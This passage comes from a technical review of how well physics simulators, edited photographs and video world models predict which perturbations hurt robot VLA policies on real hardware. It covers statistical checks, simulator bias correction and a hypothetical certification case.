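| Spearman correlation, edited images, with the other policy's settings | 0.56 | 0.52 |

With 12 conditions, a random order would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 less than once in 100 tries. Majumdar and colleagues describe the prediction errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. With that many trials, chance alone would put even a perfect prediction about 9 points off. Their description is therefore fair for the hybrid policy but not for the diffusion policy, whose error is twice that.

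For the hybrid policy, RoboART also ordered the broader factors correctly, placing new lighting and table colours between the mild distractors and the change in table height. Much of this order could have been guessed from the demonstrations, which varied the objects but always used the same lighting and pink mat. But RoboART also correctly predicted that the diffusion policy was more vulnerable than the hybrid to blue light and to the new table height. The demonstrations couldn't have revealed this difference, because both policies were trained on them.

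The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because RoboART's correlations depend on its two main settings, the number k of similar images and the number of training images to compare against. The reported results use 5 and 3,000 for the hybrid policy and 10 and 500 for the diffusion policy. Swapping the settings between the policies lowers both correlations to between 0.5 and 0.6. Across all the settings that Majumdar and colleagues list, the diffusion policy's correlation ranges from 0.17 to 0.75. A team with no robot results for its perturbations would have no obvious way to choose the settings.

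To test the second half of the method separately, Majumdar and colleagues replaced the edited images with real photographs from the start of the robot trials. If poor editing were the main source of error, the predictions should have improved. Instead, they got worse for the hybrid policy. For the diffusion policy, the predicted ranking improved slightly but the error did not. Majumdar and colleagues note that this test had only about 20 photographs per condition, which made its predictions noisier. For the diffusion policy, they also had to loosen the threshold because the original marked most photographs as anomalies. The test suggests that the link between unfamiliar images and failure limits the method at least as much as the realism of the edits does.

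### What an edited photograph leaves out

RoboART uses only the first moment of an episode and not the policy's movements, so it tests perception but not contact. A heavier can looks the same in a photograph, and a trash can may matter only when the arm's elbow reaches it two seconds later. The method did predict the harm from the new table height, which changes the movement the arm has to make, but it did so because the zoomed image looked unfamiliar. It would have predicted the same harm for a policy that had learned to handle the new height but whose embedding of the image was still shifted.

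The edits also have visual flaws. Lighting edits change the colours but don't move the shadows. The program edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new object can appear in inconsistent positions in the two views. A policy that relies on both cameras may then react to the inconsistency rather than to the object.

### Running the policy inside a video model

An action-conditioned video model, often called a world model, generates the next camera images from past images and the robot's commands. The policy responds with new commands, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. Unlike RoboART, this method tests the policy's movements, including how it reacts after a mistake.

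*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* used this approach to rank perturbation factors for a two-armed robot. The Google DeepMind team fine-tuned Veo 2, a general text-to-video model, on robot recordings so that its videos follow a given sequence of robot poses. An image editor perturbs the scene in the overhead photograph, and another version of Veo generates the other three camera views from the edited photograph, which avoids RoboART's problem of editing each camera view separately. The policy then acts in the generated video for eight seconds, and a person judges whether it succeeded.

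The team tested four factors across five tasks:

- a red, green or blue cloth in the background
- a small unfamiliar soft toy, 3–4 inches in size, as a distractor
- a large one, 10–12 inches in size
- an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle, such as a pink kitchen brush

The team matched these changes by instance, rebuilding the edited scenes on the real table as closely as it could.

For the policy with the best nominal results, the video model predicted that the distractors would hurt performance least and the unfamiliar object most, with the cloth in between. The real trials broadly confirmed this (MMRV 0.06, Pearson r 0.86), though real success rates were higher than predicted.

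This is one of the few direct tests of whether factor rankings agree for a VLA, but it covers four factors and one policy. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would reach an r of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The MMRV also shows that the predicted order was not perfect. If the only error was one swapped pair, the two factors were about 12 points apart on the robot. The team ran just over 1,600 real trials, probably about 50 for each policy and factor. The difference between two success rates from 50 trials each has a standard error of about 10 points, so the swap may be due to chance in the robot trials.

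The result with the unfamiliar object is the hardest to interpret because the object may have been unfamiliar to the video model too. If the model renders a brush badly as the gripper closes on it, the policy will fail in the video for a reason that wouldn't be present in a real test. But the generated videos suggest a more ordinary cause for many of the failures. When told to pick up the pink brush, the policy reached for a banana, a more familiar object. A team could respond to that finding, for instance by collecting demonstrations with a wider range of named objects.

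### What the 2026 video models tested

Most video-model studies since then have compared policies. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a video model on DROID and started it from the first camera images of real RoboArena episodes. Across eight policies, its scores had a Pearson r of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. These are among the highest correlations for any kind of simulator, but they don't measure whether the model ranks perturbation factors in the same order as real-robot tests.

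*GigaWorld-1* (2026) comes closer, with generated videos that change the objects or the background, but these are examples rather than a ranking. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted and reference success rates over 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, but these include only two visual settings, and the reference rates come from a physics simulator instead of a robot.

A result from Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, matters more for perturbation tests. They trained a video model on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table and used it to evaluate seven versions of π0.5. On the same task, predicted and real success had an r of 0.984 and an MMRV of 0.022. They then swapped the destinations of the objects, which left the look of the scene and the basic movements unchanged. r fell to 0.870 and MMRV rose to 0.171. The three older video models in the comparison also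 had lower correlations on the swapped task. (All these figures pool three success criteria, so part of each r reflects that lifting an object is easier than placing it correctly.)

A video model can become less accurate as test conditions move away from its training data, and perturbation tests are designed to create such conditions. The same conditions are also hard for the policy, so the predicted drop in success combines the policy's failures with the video model's errors.

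### Invented successes and invented failures

Video models can underestimate or overestimate a policy's success. Veo's predicted success rates were too low, and *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports the same for models trained only on general robot data. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made the tasks easier than they were on the robot, and *GigaWorld-1* found that its baseline models often overestimated success.

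Like a visual gap, such errors can change the ranking if they are larger for some factors than for others. Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time with distractors and 50% with a new tablecloth. If the distractors make the video model lose the target object in a quarter of the runs that should have succeeded, the predicted rate with distractors falls to 45%, which reverses the order. Veo is known to make objects appear from nowhere during contact, especially with small objects.

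How the scorer treats such faults also matters. In *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), a run counts as a success only if the target object stays visible throughout, so the policy is penalised whenever the model loses the object. Jeon and colleagues instead ask a vision-language model to score progress from 0 to 5 and to give credit for what the policy achieved before the video went wrong. Tseng and colleagues stop a run early if the movements in the video no longer match the policy's commands, which they check by having the same network work out the commands from the generated frames. A team that ranks factors this way should report how many runs went wrong or stopped early under each factor. If one factor has many more of these runs than the others, its rank is weak evidence about the policy.

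Invented successes are harder to notice, because nothing in the video looks wrong. A model can generate several plausible futures from the same commands, and an ordinary run shows only one. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot dropping an open bag from high above a table, where the bag may or may not spill. In tests on driving and manipulation, ordinary runs caught 54% of the cases that could end badly. Steering the model towards bad but plausible outcomes raised this to 94%. Steering helps find failures, but because it looks for the worst case, it doesn't give a success rate for ranking factors.

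### Control over the perturbation

Sedlacek and colleagues chose a physics simulator for REALM partly because video models don't give precise control over properties such as object mass, object pose and lighting, and don't guarantee correct physics. In a physics simulator, a user can move a mug exactly 10 cm or double its weight, whereas an image editor takes instructions in words and the video model has no setting for the mug's weight.

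The existing tests don't resolve this objection. None of the four factors in the Veo study was mass, pose or lighting. RoboART did include lighting, but as a strong tint over part of the image. Video models have some support, but only for factors that are easy to describe in words and to buy in a shop, such as a cloth or a soft toy.

The case for video models is that they save work. A physics simulator needs a 3D model of every object, with its mass and friction, and soft objects and liquids are especially hard to simulate. A video model needs only a photograph of the object, and the policy's first input images are real or lightly edited, so the visual gap starts small. The gap can grow as the model generates new frames from its own earlier ones, which is one reason Veo's runs lasted only eight seconds, though Jeon and colleagues' runs lasted 30 seconds.

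Learned video models avoid the work of building assets, but someone still has to collect robot recordings to train them. The model from *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* reached a correlation of 0.87 with real results only after further training on real data. Computing time also reduces the savings. Jeon and colleagues needed 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor for 4,186 runs, or about 1.4 minutes per run. That is no faster than RoboDojo's physical trials, though many processors can work at once.

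A team could recover some of the control by setting up each perturbed scene by hand, photographing it with all the robot's cameras, and running the trials in the video model of Jeon and colleagues, which starts from real images. Each scene would need setting up only a few times instead of 20 or more. The lighting, shadows and object positions would be correct in the first frame and consistent between the cameras, but the video model might not keep them correct once the arm starts moving. The images would also still not show an object's mass.

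## Deciding when simulated tests can replace robot trials

Li and colleagues write that their simulator isn't meant to fully replace real evaluation, because a simulator is always an imperfect proxy. But few teams need a full replacement. They need to know whether simulation is good enough for a particular decision, and some decisions require much closer agreement between simulated and real results than others.

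### Four uses and the agreement each needs

| Use | What simulation has to get right | Result on the robot that would justify relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which robot tests to run first | The most harmful factors are in the worse half of the simulated ranking | No factor from the milder half turns out to be severe |
| Choosing which data to collect | The worst two factors | The robot's worst two are among simulation's worst three, and the policy fails in the same way |
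| Comparing how robust two policies are | Which policy loses more under each factor | The direction is right wherever the two real drops differ by 20 points or more |
| Certifying a success rate | The rate itself, within a stated margin | A confidence interval that uses real trials lies above the required rate |

The limits in the last column are judgement calls. A team should write down its own before it sees any robot results.

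Using simulation to choose the order of robot tests requires the least agreement between the two, because the robot tests will correct most mistakes. Using it to decide which demonstrations to collect requires more, since a false alarm can waste days of collection.

Comparing two policies in simulation is harder than finding the factors that hurt each one most. SIMPLER identified the two worst factors for both RT-1 policies, but it got the direction of the effect of image augmentation right for only three of the five factors. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, the simulators that ranked policies better also reproduced the perturbation effects better. But the study covered only three simulators, too few to rule out chance, so a good record of ranking policies isn't enough to show that a simulator will reproduce perturbation effects.

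For certification, Yang and colleagues propose estimating the probability that real success exceeds a threshold, given the simulated result. They leave the measurement to future work, but a team with enough past data could estimate this probability by counting. Suppose it has tested 40 conditions both in simulation and on the robot, simulated success was at least 85% in 20 of them, and the robot reached 80% in 16 of those 20. A new condition with simulated success of at least 85% then has about a 16 in 20 chance of reaching 80% on the robot. This estimate holds only if the new condition resembles the old ones.

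### A small paired check

1. Write down the use and the agreement it needs.
2. Compare the nominal condition in simulation and on the robot, and check that the policy succeeds often enough in both for a drop to show.
3. Run every factor in simulation, at two or three severities.
4. On the robot, test the two or three factors that did most harm in simulation and at least two that did little.
5. Predict the result for one more factor, write the prediction down, and then test it.
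6. Compare the results with the requirement from step 1. If they fall short, repair the simulator or do that part of the testing on the robot.

The mild factors in step 4 are worth testing even though a busy team will want to skip them, because a failure that simulation misses stays hidden until deployment if nobody tests for it. A false alarm uses up some robot trials, but those trials also correct it. A team that had used VLA-Arena and then tested only its worst factor, layout, would have confirmed a real weakness and missed a bigger one, unseen objects.

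A factor that looks mild in simulation needs only enough robot trials to check that it isn't severe. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time in the nominal condition, ten trials with a pass mark of seven successes work fairly well. A harmless factor fails this screen 12% of the time, which requires another ten trials. A factor that cuts success to 40% passes only 5% of the time, but one that cuts it to 60% passes 38% of the time, so the screen reliably catches only severe factors.

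The best mild factors to screen are those the simulator is most likely to get wrong, such as clutter near the arm's path or a heavier object. If one fails, the team should screen all the others.

Recording how each trial failed is also worthwhile. Yang and colleagues list five categories: a missed grasp, a dropped object, an invalid movement command, a target out of reach, and a wrong decision such as picking the wrong object. Suppose new dishes lower success to 45% both in simulation and on the real robot, but the real gripper drops them while the simulated one reaches for the wrong dish. The rates then agree by luck, and a team relying on the simulation would collect the wrong data.

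#### Holding one factor out

Teams usually adjust a simulator until its results look right, which makes the factors they adjusted poor evidence of whether simulated and real tests agree. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, researchers tuned the simulated lights until the policy succeeded as often as possible, which was reasonable for estimating an average success rate. In a comparison of factors, though, the same tuning would make the nominal lighting the policy's best, so any other lighting would tend to look harmful.

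Step 5 guards against this, and the wrapped-arm test by Li and colleagues is a good example to follow. The held-out factor should differ in kind from the ones used for tuning, so a team that tuned textures and lights should hold out an object position or an unseen object. The prediction should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as the average drop over the factors already tested.

#### When to repeat the check

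A passed check applies only to the policy type, robot, camera arrangement and task family tested. SIMPLER's good agreement for RT-1 didn't carry over to VLAs, and much smaller changes can matter. In one experiment with π0 and a single simulator, paired real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59 when the object could start in any of four places. Without the hardest place, the correlation was −0.05. The policy scored 98% on the robot from the other three, so there was almost no variation to predict.

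Retraining the policy also makes a check out of date, particularly when the retraining succeeds. After a team collects data for the worst factor and retrains, another factor becomes the worst, possibly one never tested on the real robot.

### The studies side by side

The factors below are those that hurt most and least, and "both" means simulation and the robot.

| Study | Design | Worst factor | Mildest factor | Agreement on the ranking |
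|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Different policies in simulation and on the robot | Camera pose on the robot; camera pose and object texture in simulation | Background on the robot; distractors or lighting in simulation | Harder and easier groups match, but not the order within them |
| Li and colleagues | Same two RT-1 policies in both | Camera pose in both | Background or lighting on the robot, depending on the policy; lighting in simulation when signs are kept | Worst two match; Spearman 0.70 to 1.00, depending on how signs are treated |
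| Pumacay and colleagues | Separately trained PerAct policies | Handled object's colour, the only large real drop reported | Handled object's size, on the robot | Not measured; R² compares tasks within each factor |
| Sedlacek and colleagues | Same three VLAs in both | Unseen objects, in simulation | Blur and contrast, in simulation | Not measured; progress correlates within each perturbation |
| *A Practical Recipe* | Same five VLAs, three simulators | Unseen objects on the robot and in REALM; layout in VLA-Arena and SIMPLER | Vision on the robot and in REALM; language in VLA-Arena and SIMPLER | All four factors in order for REALM only |
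| Majumdar and colleagues | Hybrid policy, edited photographs | Table height | Distractors | Spearman 0.8 over 12 conditions |
| Google DeepMind's Veo study | Same policy, learned video model | Unfamiliar object | Distractors | Pearson r 0.86 over four factors |

In most of these studies, simulated and real-robot tests agree better on the most harmful factor than on the least harmful one. This makes simulation useful for choosing robot tests, but it is another reason to screen factors on the robot even if they look harmless in simulation.

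A factor's name is a poor predictor of how much it hurts a policy. Lighting, for example, was among the three most damaging factors in THE COLOSSEUM but close to harmless for most VLAs. There are at least three reasons for this difference.

Which perturbations hurt a policy depends partly on its inputs and what it learned from. The policies in THE COLOSSEUM all faced the same perturbations, so differences between them can't come from the simulator. PerAct, which learned to interpret colour from scratch, did worse under coloured light. VoxPoser, which plans with large pretrained models and had no training on the benchmark, was barely affected by any perturbation on the tasks it could do. On the block-pushing task, its average success under the perturbations was within 3.21% of its unperturbed rate. Distractors hurt PerAct but not MVP-MLP, whose image network had learned from millions of everyday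 photographs. Pumacay and colleagues suggest this is because those photographs are cluttered.

The size of the change matters too. THE COLOSSEUM recoloured its lights at random, while SIMPLER only dimmed or brightened the usual light. Similarly, *A Practical Recipe* tested unseen objects using each simulator's own default set, so they may have had a small effect in VLA-Arena simply because its objects were easier.

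Rendering is the third reason, and it probably explains why SIMPLER exaggerated the harm that visual changes do to VLAs.

A ranking therefore belongs to one policy and one range of severity. In this invented example, the order of two factors depends on how far the tester goes:

| Success rate | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | 74% (half brightness) | 30% (a tenth of normal) |
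| Moved camera | 66% (2 cm) | 35% (10 cm) |

Camera changes hurt the policy more than lighting changes when both are mild, but lighting changes hurt more when both are strong. A useful report would give the severities along with the ranking. Simulation is well suited to measuring how performance changes with severity, and the team can then run robot trials at the severity they expect in use.

### Combined changes

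Real rooms change in several ways at once, and simulation can be right about every single factor and wrong about two together. Suppose these are the success rates of an invented policy:

| Success rate (%) | Robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 80 | 80 |
| Dimmer light | 70 | 70 |
| Distractors | 60 | 60 |
| Moved camera | 45 | 45 |
| Dimmer light and distractors | 30 | 60 |

On the robot, the camera image gets noisy in dim light, and the policy can no longer tell the mug from the clutter by its colour. The renderer adds no noise, so in simulation the policy does as well with distractors in dim light as with distractors alone. Simulation and robot agree perfectly on every measure that considers one factor at a time. Yet a team relying on the simulated results would worry most about the moved camera, when a dim, cluttered table does more damage.

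The interaction between two factors f and g is the part of their joint effect that the separate effects don't add up to:

interaction = p_fg − p_f − p_g + p₀

The interaction between the two factors here is 30 − 70 − 60 + 80 = −20 points on the robot and +10 in simulation. Adding the two drops would predict a joint success rate of 50% on the robot, and taking the worse factor alone would predict 60%. The worse-factor rule is a sensible first guess because it held for most, but not all, of the pairs that Xie and colleagues simulated.

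Measuring an interaction takes many trials because it is calculated from four success rates, each with its own sampling error. With 20 trials for each rate, the interaction's standard error in this example is about 20 points, as large as the interaction itself. Testing the simulated prediction for the combination directly takes fewer trials. If simulation predicts 60% success and the robot succeeds in 6 of 20 trials, the gap is almost three standard errors.

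Five factors give 26 combinations of two or more, which is too many to test on a robot. A team can run them all in simulation, then run robot trials on the combination that hurts the policy most in simulation and the one it expects most often in use, such as evening light with dishes on the table.

A drop in success under combined perturbations isn't always a sign of missing training data. Switching on all of THE COLOSSEUM's perturbations cut PerAct's average success from 34.5% to 6.4%. Training with all of them on raised the rate by 21.1 points, to about 27.5%. The remaining gap suggests that the perturbations also made the tasks harder.

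### Correcting simulated results with a few robot trials

A team that needs a success rate and not just a ranking can use a few paired trials to remove the simulator's bias. It runs the policy in many simulated scenes and sets up a random selection of scenes on the robot as well. Call the real outcome Y and the simulated outcome of the same scene F. With n paired scenes and N further simulated ones, the estimate is

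estimate = (1/N) Σ F + (1/n) Σ (Y − F)

The first term is the simulated average. The second is the average difference between the robot and simulator results, so if the simulator overestimates by 10 points on average, this term subtracts those 10 points.

Whether this beats the n real trials alone depends on how closely the paired outcomes agree. If simulation is unlimited, the first term adds no noise, and the variance of the estimate is

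(σ_Y² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Yσ_F) / n

where σ_Y² and σ_F² are the variances of the real and simulated outcomes and ρ is their correlation. If the two variances are equal, this is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, while real trials alone give σ²/n. The corrected estimate is better only if 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, which means that ρ must exceed 0.5. With a lower correlation, the correction adds more noise than the simulation removes.

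A weight w on the simulated results avoids this loss:

estimate = (1/n) Σ Y + w × [ (1/N) Σ F − (1/n) Σ F ]

The variance is lowest, at σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n, when w = ρσ_Y/σ_F. The table gives the variance as a fraction of the variance from real trials alone, which is also the fraction of robot trials needed for equal precision.

| Correlation of paired outcomes | Plain correction | Tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
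| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The correlation here is between simulated and real outcomes in individual scenes, so it is a different measure from the correlations of 0.9 and more that studies report between average success rates. A simulator could predict a robot's 70% success rate exactly and still have a correlation of zero, if the scenes where it fails are unrelated to the scenes where the robot fails.

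#### What SureSim saved

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* introduced SureSim, which uses the plain correction and adds confidence intervals that hold for any number of trials. The researchers collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from one photograph. They used more than 2,100 other simulated objects for the extra scenes.

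Individual outcomes are hard to predict, so the study gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp and averaged 20 simulated runs around each real starting position. Averaging makes the simulated score F less variable than the real score Y, which lowers the correlation needed to break even from 0.5 to σ_F/(2σ_Y).

| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real evaluations saved |
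|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

All three rows use 60 paired evaluations. For the diffusion policy, each evaluation was the average of five robot runs with one object, so the 60 evaluations took 300 runs. The variances in the first row suggest a saving of almost half, but the actual saving was about a quarter. Much of the gap is probably due to the guarantee, because intervals that hold for any distribution of scores have to be wide when there are few trials.

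Tuning the weight is risky in small samples. The researchers also tried a method that tunes the weight, and its intervals contained the true average less often as they added simulated runs.

The correction doesn't improve the ranking of factors if a team adds the same average difference to every factor's simulated rate, because the order stays the same. To improve the ranking, each factor needs its own paired trials. The paired scenes must also be selected at random, because a team that picks scenes that are easy to set up will measure the simulator's error only on those scenes.

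### A worked case

A hypothetical team has a VLA that puts dishes in a rack, and it wants to know which demonstrations to collect. It decides in advance to trust simulation if the two factors that hurt the policy most on the robot are among the three that hurt it most in simulation, and no mild factor fails the ten-trial screen. It ran 200 simulated trials per condition.

| Condition | Simulation | Robot |
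|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 78% | 16 of 20 |
| Wrist camera moved 3 cm | 34% | 6 of 20 |
| Unseen dish | 46% | 9 of 20 |
| Dish further from its usual spot | 58% | Held out |
| New tablecloth | 66% | Not yet tested |
| Distractors | 69% | 7 of 20 |
| External camera moved | 71% | Not yet tested |
| Dimmer light | 75% | 8 of 10 |

With distractors on the table, the policy succeeded in only 3 of the first 10 robot trials, so the team ran 10 more. Simulation had missed a severe factor, and the check failed. The videos showed the gripper hitting a bottle on the way to the rack, whereas the simulated distractors stood at the edge of the table. When the team moved the simulated distractors to match the real ones, simulated success fell from 69% to 38%. That result can't count as agreement, because the team had already seen the robot results.

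The held-out factor gave a fairer test. If the true success rate were 58%, 8 to 15 successes in 20 trials would be unsurprising, and the robot had 11. The team then screened the tablecloth, which passed with 8 successes in 10 trials, and the external camera, which passed with 7.

The first check took 130 robot trials, only 30 fewer than testing all eight conditions 20 times each. The team saves more trials afterwards by using the repaired simulator to try other severities and combinations, and to screen retrained versions of the policy before a smaller robot check.

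For now, it splits the new demonstrations between the wrist camera and the distractors, because the robot's rates of 30% and 35% are too close to tell which is worse.

After retraining, a café asks for evidence that the policy will succeed at least 70% of the time. The team generates 1,060 simulated scenes with the café's usual mix of light, clutter and dish positions, and sets up 60 of them, chosen at random, on the robot. In the other 1,000, simulated success is 74%. The 60 paired scenes came out like this:

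| | Simulation succeeded | Simulation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 37 | 2 |
| Robot failed | 8 | 13 |

The robot succeeded in 39 of 60 scenes (65%) and the simulation in 45 (75%). The corrected estimate is 74 + (65 − 75) = 64%. The paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.63, so the best weight is about 0.69, which also gives 64%.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
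| 1,000 simulated scenes alone | 74% | 1.4 points |
| 60 robot trials alone | 65% | 6.2 points |
| Plain correction | 64% | 5.3 points |
| Tuned weight | 64% | 4.9 points |

With the tuned weight, the 60 robot trials give about as much precision as 95 would without simulation, or slightly less because the weight was chosen using the same 60 scenes. The 95% interval runs from about 55% to 74%.

Using simulation alone, the team would have estimated the success rate at between 71% and 77% and certified the policy. The corrected estimate is below the café's 70% threshold, so the team doesn't certify it. The videos of the eight scenes where only the simulated robot succeeded are worth watching first, because they show what the simulator still gets wrong.
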